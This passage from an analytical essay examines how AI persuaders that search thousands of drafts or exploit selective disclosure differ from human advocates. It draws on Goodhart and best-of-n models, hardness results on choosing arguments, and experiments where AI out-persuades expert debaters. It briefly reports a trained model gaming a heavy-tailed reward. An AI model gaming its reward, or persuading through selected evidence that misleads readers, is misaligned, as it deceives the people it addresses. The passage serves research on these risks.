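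Truncation is closer to what happens when Ana asks an AI system for reasons until she is satisfied, but in that case she can count her attempts. Clearing a bar of 3 takes about 44 attempts on average if the claim is true and about 740 if it is false, so the number of attempts is far better evidence than the argument she ends up with. If a company does the searching, she doesn't see how many attempts it made.

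An earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) found that selection can help even an evaluator who is unaware of it, provided that the evaluator is strongly inclined to say no. Someone who would reject nearly every letter, including the sound ones, may gain more from accepting additional true claims than they lose from accepting additional false ones. The same version found that not knowing the number of candidates tends to hurt the evaluator, but that selected evidence can still be better than random evidence.

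### Whether people make the correction

This helps little if real readers don't correct for selection. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested whether they do in a Montreal laboratory, using a game in which the right correction is easy to calculate. A project consists of two bins. Each holds 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability, and every red ball is worth one point. One player, the researcher, wants the project to go ahead and chooses which bin to open. Another player, the evaluator, sees its contents and either implements the project or keeps a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher chose blindly for 30 rounds. For another 30, the researcher privately saw the colour of one bin before choosing, and the evaluators knew this.

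Suppose the open bin is red. If the researcher chose blindly, the other bin is equally likely to be red or blue, and the project is worth 75 points on average. A researcher who has looked can show red in three of the four equally likely cases: both bins are red, only the left one is, or only the right one is. The project is then worth 100, 50 or 50 points, an average of about 67. An evaluator who could keep 70 points instead should therefore implement the project if the researcher chose blindly and reject it if the researcher looked first.

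Evaluators playing against humans implemented it 51% of the time in the blind rounds and 46% of the time when the researcher had looked. Against robots that always used the best strategy, the figures were 65% and 46%. The correct figures were 100% and 0%, so evaluators adjusted in the right direction but far too little.

That mistake lowered the average score only from 70 points to 67. Blue bins gave a clearer test, because a robot that had looked would show a blue bin only if both bins were blue, which meant the project was worthless. Evaluators still gave up 10 points to implement it 37% of the time, compared with 88% in the blind rounds, where implementing it was the right choice.

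The experiment was small, with 18 evaluators playing against humans and 18 against robots, and everyone played the blind rounds first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. The evaluators' task was also much easier than Ana's, because the researcher had only two bins to choose from, and the evaluators knew the rules and saw the results of every earlier round. People are unlikely to do better with an unknown number of drafts and no feedback.

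In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, a design that separated the effect of selecting evidence from that of concealing it. The results confirm the theory's main qualitative predictions. Degan and colleagues similarly found that evaluators mostly responded to changes in the game in the predicted direction. People seem to have some idea that selection matters, but they discount for it too little.

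### Merit and error

A more realistic model splits each draft's score into merit and error. Merit is how good a reason the draft gives. Error is whatever else affects the score, such as a flattering opening or the word "inconvenience". The persuader sees only the total and picks the highest-scoring draft.

If merit and error are normally distributed, picking the top score from a larger number of drafts also finds more merit. Suppose merit and error are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. Merit then accounts for four fifths of the winner's score on average. The top score among a thousand drafts is about 7.2, of which 5.8 is merit and 1.4 is error. Selecting for persuasion would give Ana better reasons, along with some that only seem good.

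This can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. For example, one draft in a thousand might contain a phrase that raises its score enormously, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The chance that at least one of the lawyer's six drafts contains such a phrase is 0.6%, so his best draft nearly always wins for other reasons. For the AI system's two thousand drafts, the chance is 86%. When one does contain the phrase, the system sends a draft that won because of it and whose reasoning is probably no better than average.

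Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If the error is independent of merit and has a sufficiently heavier tail than merit does, the average merit of drafts scoring above a threshold falls back to that of an unselected draft as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and merit has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

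They also simulated best-of-n selection with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each size. Merit had twice the standard deviation of error in every case but the last, where the error had infinite variance. With normal error, merit kept rising as n grew. Six other combinations used heavier-tailed error, drawn from lognormal or Student's t distributions. In five of these, merit rose at first and then began to decline somewhere between 100 and 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, it peaked only near the top of the range. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, merit never got clearly above zero.

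The declines matter more than the Lévy case for the comparison with human advocates. If a search starts to do harm only after several hundred candidates, then lawyers have always considered too few for their search to harm what people learn from them.

The simulations and proofs about selection assume that error is independent of merit, which the paper describes as doubtful in practice. If error depends on merit, selection can fail even without heavy tails. In one of the paper's examples, scores are noisy for mediocre candidates and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates that got lucky, and searching through more candidates only finds luckier ones. Arguments may well be like this, because presentation can help a weak case more than it can help a proof.

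Real scoring systems offer some reassurance. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a chatbot's answer, and found scores consistent with light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normal. But an answer's power to change minds could have a different tail from its predicted rating.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a less alarming result for best-of-n selection in particular. It describes tails with a number θ, which is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy ones. The gain in score from picking the best of n drafts can grow no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Heavier tails allow larger gains, but the gains still slow down as n grows. Going from six drafts to two thousand roughly doubles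 the limit when θ is 2, quadruples it when θ is 1, and multiplies it by 18 when θ is 0.5.

Best-of-n selection can make any draft at most n times as likely as it was, so a trick that turns up once in a billion drafts would almost certainly not appear among two thousand. Training a model to get high scores has no such built-in limit and could make the trick common. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original model by the usual measure and being no better than it. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on a score that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Partway through training, its text was still reasonable, but by the end it was full of that word and the score had passed a billion.

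Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n selection avoids the severe version of the problem. But their limit applies to the score, and a letter's merit can fall while its score stays modest. The limit also doesn't cover most of the distributions that caused problems in the simulations, because lognormal, Student's t and Lévy tails are all heavier than any value of θ can describe, however small.

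### How more drafts could change the kind of evidence

We can use this model to express Yudkowsky's suggestion that human judgment can withstand only a certain intensity of search. Suppose again that strengths average 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, and that Ana, a wary reader, is convinced only by arguments stronger than 3.

| Drafts compared | Convinced if the claim is true | Convinced if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
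|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.8% | 16 |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74% | 1.35 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Her bar works very well against a lawyer. Each draft takes him hours, so he writes few and stays near the top of the table. If he convinces her, that is about as good evidence as if he had sent his first draft. The AI system uses the same method and differs only in the number of drafts it writes, but that number is large enough that its success in convincing her is almost no evidence.

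But Ana can fix her rule by raising her bar from 3 to 4 for the AI system. Its letters then convince her 93% of the time when the claim is true and 6% of the time when it is false, a ratio of about 15. To do this, she needs to know roughly how many drafts the system tried, and she has to be able to resist an argument that would have convinced her coming from anyone else. By the evidential test, this is still a difference in degree, because a larger discount corrects for it.

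The remedy no longer works after a small change to the model. People arguing for false claims are less constrained by the facts, so their arguments might vary more in strength, with some absurd and some better than any argument for a true claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that arguments for false claims still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 1.5. With six drafts on each side, the best argument for a true claim has an average strength of 2.27 and the best for a false claim 1.90. With two thousand drafts on each side, the averages are 4.43 and 5.15. The false claim's average becomes the higher one at about 27 drafts. A bar of 2 would still work reasonably well for Ana against lawyers, who would convince her 65% of the time when right and 44% when wrong. Against the AI system no bar would work, and a very convincing letter would be a reason to think its claim false. By the evidential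 test this is a difference in kind, even though it results only from the number of drafts.

Which of these models fits human readers depends on how much more persuasive the best message in thousands is than a merely good one, and on whether better reasons explain the difference. Nobody has measured this. If people's answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, estimating one message's effect to within a standard error of 2 points takes about 225 readers, so testing two thousand messages would take about 450,000. One experiment that selected messages for real people chose the best of 12, which would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above average if persuasiveness were normally distributed.

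Nobody can be more than completely convinced, so the distribution of persuasive effects can't have an infinitely long tail, but the tail can still be long enough to be dangerous. If ordinary messages moved readers by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, a phrase that moved most readers by 60 would be an extreme outlier.

An AI system can avoid testing drafts on people by scoring them with a model of its readers, but this adds a second source of error. If the model occasionally gives a huge score to a letter that doesn't persuade real readers, a longer search will find that letter, and Ana will reject it. Heavy-tailed error in the system's model of Ana would therefore protect her, although the same kind of error in her own judgment would leave her exposed.

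## How human advocates search for arguments and what limits them

The reply to the overgeneralization objection depends on the assumption that people compare only a few candidate arguments. That is plausible for a lawyer with only an afternoon to prepare, but less plausible for a political party with a research budget.

### Why a persuasive set of facts is hard to find

Suppose Ana's lawyer is arguing for a bypass and knows that accidents on the High Street fell by a third last year. On its own this hurts his case, because a street that is getting safer needs a bypass less. He also knows that roadworks sent lorries around the town for most of the year, which on its own suggests that they can already avoid the centre. Together the two facts help him a lot, because accidents fell when the lorries went elsewhere. If Ana then hears that the police installed speed cameras in January, his case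 weakens, because the cameras may explain the fall. It recovers if she also hears that the cameras didn't work until December.

An advocate can't judge his facts one at a time, because a fact that ruins one selection may make another work. He has to judge whole selections, and thirty facts allow about a billion of them.

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) formulates the search for arguments as a precise problem. A persuader has a list of facts and may reveal any of them to a listener, who updates her beliefs on those alone. The problem is to decide whether any selection would raise her confidence in a claim to a given threshold, such as 90%. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody has found a fast method for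 any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. With known methods, the work can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

Checking a selection is simple. One takes all the possibilities that fit the revealed facts and calculates the share of them, weighted by probability, in which the claim is true. To show that finding a selection is hard, Wojtowicz translates a known hard problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover asks whether some of the sets in a collection contain every element exactly once between them. The published translation has a gap because it treats sets as non-overlapping whenever no element belongs to all of them. For example, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} have no element common to all three, but every pair overlaps.

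The theorem is still true, and a different translation proves it. Suppose Ana has six doubts about the bypass and won't be convinced until the letter has answered all of them. Each fact answers some doubts but also lowers her confidence a little, because it rules out one of the ways the bypass could turn out well. The lawyer therefore needs the smallest set of facts that together answer every doubt. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for persuasion would also be a fast method for set cover.

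The obvious shortcut, starting with the fact that answers the most doubts, can fail even with three facts. Suppose fact A answers doubts 1, 2 and 3, fact B answers 4, 5 and 6, and fact C answers 1, 2, 4 and 5. A lawyer who uses this shortcut picks C first and then still needs both A and B, which would have been enough without C. Anyone can spot this mistake when there are only three facts, but not when there are two hundred.

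Wojtowicz thinks the gap between finding and checking helps explain why people are persuadable even when all the facts are public. Ana could have looked up every fact in the lawyer's letter, but she would have had to find the combination herself. Once the lawyer gives it to her, she can take it in quickly. Wojtowicz compares this with mathematical proof, which is also easier to check than to find. But someone who checks a proof learns that the theorem is true, whereas checking a selection of facts shows only that those facts, taken alone, support the claim. The selection may leave out the fact about the speed cameras.

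The theorem is also about the worst case, and plenty of advocacy is easy. In Wojtowicz's example, a persuader who wants the average of a set of normally distributed measurements to look high reveals only the high ones. Reporting only the heads from Yudkowsky's coin is just as easy. When each fact bears on the claim independently of the others, the persuader can keep those that help and drop the rest, so thirty facts take thirty decisions instead of a billion.

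### What faster computers change

The theorem applies to AI systems too. In the worst case, where a persuader has to try every selection of facts, each extra fact doubles the work, so a machine a million times as fast as the lawyer can handle only about twenty more facts in the same time.

Real letters are rarely the worst case. If this one has room for three facts out of thirty, there are 4,060 possible selections, which is too many for the lawyer to check but easy for a computer. The gap between human and AI search should be widest on problems of this medium size. A persuader also needs only a good selection, not the best one. If there are sixty doubts to answer, repeatedly picking the fact that answers the most remaining doubts never takes more than about five times the minimum number of facts, and usually takes far fewer.

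Good approximations aren't always available. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) considers senders such as a prosecutor who commits in advance to which evidence to show a judge in each situation. It proves that some versions of the prosecutor's problem are hard to solve even approximately, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. If the judge instead commits in advance to which evidence will satisfy her, finding a rule within a factor of two of the best can also be intractable.

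More importantly, in Wojtowicz's model the persuader can look up the listener's beliefs. In practice, nobody knows how confident Ana would be after hearing about the lorries but not the cameras. The lawyer guesses and the AI system predicts, but either would have to try the letter on people to find out. Cheap computation helps much more with writing candidate letters than with learning their effects.

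### Organized human search

Human organizations have been paying for that knowledge for years. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents, about as many people as it would take to test all two thousand of the AI system's letters. Respondents watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

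The advertisements' effects differed by small amounts, but these differences were large compared with the average effect. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages and spreads. They are based on the assumptions that true effects follow a bell curve and that tests always identify the best advertisement.

| Elections | Average effect (pp) | Standard deviation between ads (pp) | Best of 4 (pp) | Best of 2,000 (pp) |
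|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The average experiment compared about four advertisements. On these assumptions, a persuader who compared five hundred times as many would find a message less than twice as effective. That looks like a difference in degree, but 617 advertisements are too few to reveal an exceptionally persuasive message that occurs once in several thousand. The effects are also about 100 times smaller outside surveys, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

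Testing advertisements is still worth the cost in a simulation by Hewitt and colleagues. Their simulated Senate campaign pays $15,000 to make each advertisement, $2.50 for each test respondent and $200 in broadcasting for each vote gained. With a budget of $1 million, testing adds 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that broadcasting alone would win. With $5 million, it adds 15,197 votes to the 25,000 from broadcasting alone. The best strategy is to spend about 10–13% of the budget on experiments, so even the $5 million campaign could afford to make only about forty advertisements. A campaign that uses an AI system to write letters avoids most of the $15,000 but still has to pay respondents, unless the system can predict their reactions.

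Campaign professionals evidently can't predict well which advertisements will work. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, testimonials, new facts and appeals to anger. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a consistent, statistically significant result, and it concerned how much people liked the candidate, not how they would vote. If an AI system could predict which message would work, it would have a model of the audience that well-funded human organizations lack.

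In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found even less variation. During the 2016 presidential campaign they ran 59 experiments on 49 prominent advertisements with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting was 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. The advertisements' effects differed no more than chance would explain, and it made little difference whether the advertisements attacked or promoted a candidate, or who was watching.

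The two studies are compatible, because a spread of 0.3 points would be too small to detect with 34,000 people. Their implications for AI depend on why professional advertisements are so similar in effect. Perhaps a short political video can't do much more than these did, and searching harder would gain little. Or perhaps advertising professionals all explore the same few ideas and miss much stronger ones. Neither study can rule out this second possibility, because both tested only what professionals had chosen to produce.

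A lone lawyer is the wrong benchmark for a well-funded AI persuader, because political campaigns already test their advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues report that Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

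Religions and political ideologies may be the products of a still larger search. A church with ten thousand preachers who each give fifty sermons a year tries out half a million sermons annually. Preachers repeat and copy the ones that move a congregation, so the stories and arguments still in use after a few centuries have outlasted an enormous number of rivals. If every search much larger than one person's could overcome listeners' defences, religions and ideologies should have overcome them long ago.

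Incompatible religions have each convinced hundreds of millions of people, and most of those religions must be wrong about a good deal. Many people already think that finding one's childhood faith convincing is weak evidence for it. They are applying something like the debunking argument to a purely human process, so their suspicion must come from heavy selection and not from the use of machines.

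But the comparison exaggerates how hard religions search for *arguments*. Most believers learn their religion from their parents, and a doctrine can spread through conquest, large families or the help congregations give each other. A preacher gets vague feedback and gives everyone in the room the same sermon, whereas an AI system can measure the effect of each message and adjust it to one listener within minutes. A religious tradition takes generations to adjust its message, which gives its critics time to answer.

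### Time, memory and fatigue

At two hours a draft, the lawyer would need about two years of full-time work to write two thousand letters. AI systems have no such inherent limit, but whoever deploys one can restrict how much reaches the listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers imposed constraints that cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

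Memory limits how many facts an advocate can combine, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, as the example of the lorries and the cameras shows. A law firm with assistants and a database overcomes much of this limit, so an AI's natural advantage here is more over individuals than over organizations. Whether an AI system remembers what Ana said last month, though, is a product decision. Human forgetfulness also protects listeners, because someone who tells a different story at every door will eventually mix the stories up.

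AI doesn't get tired, while human organizations can only work around fatigue by using shifts. A tired canvasser may cut corners, but he also gives up on people who are hard to convince. Ana gets tired too, but she can often win by outlasting a human advocate.

### What costly search does for the listener

Listeners learn something useful when an advocate gives up. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an advocate who searches for arguments in private, pays for each attempt and hides the failures. The listener knows how much he wants to win and what each attempt costs, but not how many attempts he made. Good arguments are harder to find for a false claim, so he is more likely to give up when the claim is false. An argument he does produce is therefore evidence for the claim.

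Suppose convincing Ana is worth $1,000 to the company, and an attempt to find a favourable argument succeeds seven times in eight if the bypass is safe and one time in eight if it isn't. Ana initially thinks the bypass is as likely to be safe as not.

- If an attempt costs $250, the lawyer tries once and gives up if he fails. A favourable argument should leave Ana 87.5% confident.
- At $200, he tries a second time before giving up, so the same argument should leave her only 81% confident.
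- Below $125, he never gives up. Even for a false claim he needs only eight attempts on average, which cost less than the $1,000 he stands to gain. Ana will get an argument whatever the truth is, so it should leave her at 50%.

She can respond by asking for more arguments. At $100 an attempt, she learns nothing from one argument, but if she insists on two, the lawyer gives up whenever his first two attempts fail, and a pair of arguments is again worth 81%. The number she has to demand rises as search gets cheaper. At $10 an attempt, she learns nothing from fewer than 13 arguments, at $1 nothing from fewer than 126, and at one cent nothing from fewer than 12,501. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that if search is free, no number of arguments can persuade a rational listener. If she will hear only ten, persuasion becomes impossible once the price falls to $12.50 an attempt.

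A gradual fall in the cost of search can make an argument worthless as evidence, so that it fails the evidential test. But in the model, this depends on the ratio of the advocate's stake to the cost of an attempt, and some human advocates also have very high ratios. A company with a billion dollars at stake that pays $10,000 for each study has the same ratio as one with $1,000 at stake that pays a cent. AI could bring a problem previously found only in lobbying over very large sums to Ana's vote on a bypass.

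This is consistent with the finding that a larger search can make selected evidence more informative, which holds when the persuader sends the best of a fixed number of drafts. Here he stops once he has enough favourable arguments, so we learn little from his success unless he could realistically have failed.

Academic publishing provides weak evidence that audiences do raise their demands. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that faster computers made it easier for economists to search for favourable results, so authors may now need more robustness checks to convince an editor. In the journal *Econometrica*, the average article grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to about 37 in 2009, and the appendix grew from about 6% of the paper to about 21%. This growth could have other causes.

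Private search can even help a wary audience. In Felgenhauer and Loerke's *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (2017), the sender designs each experiment rather than using a fixed type. The receiver then gets better information than she would if she could watch every experiment, and the sender persuades her less often. This is presumably because a receiver who suspects hidden failures accepts only a test that is hard to pass by luck. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* models senders who secretly hire an agency or law firm to strengthen their case. The effect depends on whether this help improves good cases more than bad ones.

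### Reputation, conscience and professional rules

A lawyer who lies may lose future clients. An AI system can have a reputation too, and if one model talks to millions of people, a lie that a journalist exposes in one conversation makes people trust it less in all the others. AI lacks this limit only when people deploy it anonymously, such as when an operator runs the model through throwaway accounts.

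Reputation discourages lying more than it discourages selection. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender who can investigate a question secretly and at no cost, but who can't freely misreport the findings because of reputation, disclosure rules or the chance that somebody checks. If the sender can prove at least some good news, the listener interprets every message as sceptically as possible and learns exactly what the sender discovered. The sender can then influence the listener only by choosing what not to find out. The construction company did this when it commissioned two letters about safety and had nobody check whether the bypass was safe.

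Some people refuse to argue for what they believe is false. Developers can train a model to refuse too, so whether an AI system does depends on its training and deployment. The variety of human consciences is harder to reproduce. A deceptive campaign with a thousand canvassers needs all of them to go along with it, and any one of them might resign or call a newspaper. A thousand copies of one model will mostly make the same choice. That is better than relying on a thousand people if the developers trained the model well, but after bad training there may be no dissenter. Conscience does not restrain sincere advocates, who may search just as hard for arguments without feeling guilty.

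Whether professional rules limit an AI persuader depends entirely on how it is deployed, since legislators could apply the duties of a lawyer or a financial adviser to whoever runs an AI system that does the same job. Such rules usually forbid false statements but leave a lot of room to choose what to include. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the examples of a researcher who fabricates nothing but reports results selectively, a journalist who leaves out something unfavourable about a favourite candidate, and a lobbyist who hides an inconvenient analysis. An AI system that never states a falsehood could do all of these things.

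### Cross-examination and rivals

In court, the other side can ask the lawyer's witness what his figures leave out. An AI system could be questioned too, and in some ways more easily. Ana can ask it to argue against the bypass, or put the same question in a fresh conversation and compare the answers. Its two thousand drafts are also on a server, where a court or regulator could count them, whereas the lawyer's six existed only in his head. That count would help Ana decide how much to discount the system's argument. If nobody can see the records, though, she has only the system's own answers, which it may also have selected for their effect on her.

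Whether a persuader faces a rival of similar skill likewise depends on deployment. A listener can sometimes manage without a rival. Suppose Ana knows that the company has accident forecasts for five junctions, and its letter quotes four. She should assume that the fifth is bad. A company that expects this will publish any forecast better than she would assume, so it will hide only the very worst. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the advocate's interests. Here Ana has to know that there are five forecasts, and an AI system working for her might be able to tell her.

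If Ana is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition between advocates isn't generally enough to make up for it, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who connect this reasoning with the adversarial system in courts, say that for everything to come out, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. A construction company and a residents' group would meet this condition, because if the bypass is safe the company wants Ana to know, and if it is dangerous the residents do. Two construction companies bidding for the contract would not, however fiercely they compete, because both want the town to build the bypass.

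The condition also requires that the parties have the relevant information and that their claims can be checked. Competing AI systems could find more of that information than competing lawyers, but they could also produce more claims than anyone has time to check.

Real listeners are often less wary than the ones in these models. According to *Cynicism in negotiation*, buyers who know less than the seller tend to overlook the seller's motives and pay far more than a product is worth. Such a listener depends on opponents to speak up on their own, and the company can avoid those opponents by sending its message privately.

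## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

Most experiments on AI persuasion also leave out the opponent. A volunteer rates a statement, reads an argument or chats with a persuader, and then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign each volunteer a human or an AI persuader, so a large enough difference between the two groups' ratings must come from the persuaders.

Most of these experiments use policy questions, which have no agreed answer, so they are of little use for the evidential test. They are mainly relevant to the mechanism test (how AI persuades) and the range test (whether any human can match it).

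### A short history: 2024 and 2025

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic compared several of its Claude models with human writers on 56 claims about unsettled issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration. For each claim, three people competing for a bonus each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, and the models wrote arguments of the same length. The human arguments changed readers' views most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones.

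The human writers had no particular expertise in persuasion, but the comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave each model four different instructions and averaged the results, whereas a persuader who wanted to win would have used only the best instruction. The best one overall allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Anthropic also asked models to predict which arguments would persuade people, and their predictions did not match human reactions well, so the models would have been poor at the filtering that AI systems can do according to the reply to the overgeneralization objection.

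OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The company collected persuasive human replies, had its models answer the same posts, and asked human graders to score each reply from 1 to 5. A random reply from one of the models outscored a random human reply about 80–90% of the time. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range for a later model. OpenAI did not consider this clearly superhuman, because it would have expected a clearly superhuman model to score above 95%.

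The graders judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody checked whether it changed the original poster's mind. The percentages also make the models look slightly better than they are. If the scores of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, a model that wins 85% of the time typically writes a reply as good as the best of about nine human ones. The number is about five for a model that wins 80% of the time and about eighteen for one that wins 90%. A popular post on the forum gets more replies than that, so the best human reply would typically score higher than the model's.

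Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants take part in 600 short live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With that information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than a human opponent without it, which means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not tied.

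The experiment is only weak evidence that personal data gave GPT-4 its lead. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, which could easily be chance. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that GPT-4's odds were 49% higher with the data than without, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%. Human opponents who had the data did no better than those who didn't.

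Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more than it did. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they had been told to argue, so their opponents also had to overcome this self-persuasion.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30, that is a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8.

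About three quarters of the variation between the 12 comparisons in this average can't be explained by chance. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only five involved a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues built a statistical model in which the AI model, the topic and whether there was a conversation explained most of the variation. But they estimated five effects from 12 data points, and one of those effects implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that the statistical model may be overfitted.

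### The 2026 contest

Crowd workers are a weak stand-in for Ana's lawyer. Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for much stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the four experiments they ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the team registered its plans for each one before collecting data.

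In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that worked best in an earlier study of what makes AI persuasive.

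The human persuaders came from four groups:

- **Laypeople** were a representative sample of British crowd workers.
- **Tournament winners** were the best of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone would argue for.
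- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in the job.

Everyone except the laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus grew with their effectiveness relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
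|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

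Selecting the most persuasive tenth of ordinary people added about 2.5 points, and years of competitive debating added about one more. AI moved people by nearly 13 points, and its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over untrained crowd workers. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

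AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants examined. The lead was only a little smaller among participants who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

The team didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so they had little reason to trust the AI less. Telling them may not have made them more skeptical, though. Hackenburg's team cites an earlier experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the GPT-4 debates, about three quarters of GPT-4's opponents correctly guessed that they had faced an AI, and participants who thought they had faced an AI agreed with their opponent more. Salvi and colleagues say this may be because conceding to a machine is less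 embarrassing, or because people took well-written arguments as a sign of AI.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment. They got a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued for the same proposals again.

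The coached debaters had learned to write messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Their effect of 9.7 points was the largest of any human group, and the AI's was still 4.1 points larger. (The AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points when measured the same way, within a single experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.) Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, but over years, so eight hours may not show the limit of what people can learn from a persuasive AI.

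The team also tried making the AI slower and its messages shorter. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The slowed version waited about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models don't keep to word limits reliably, so the team adjusted the requested length every day to bring the overall average back to 51. For example, if the first half of the conversations had averaged 61 words per message, the next day's instruction asked for 41. The final average was 55.

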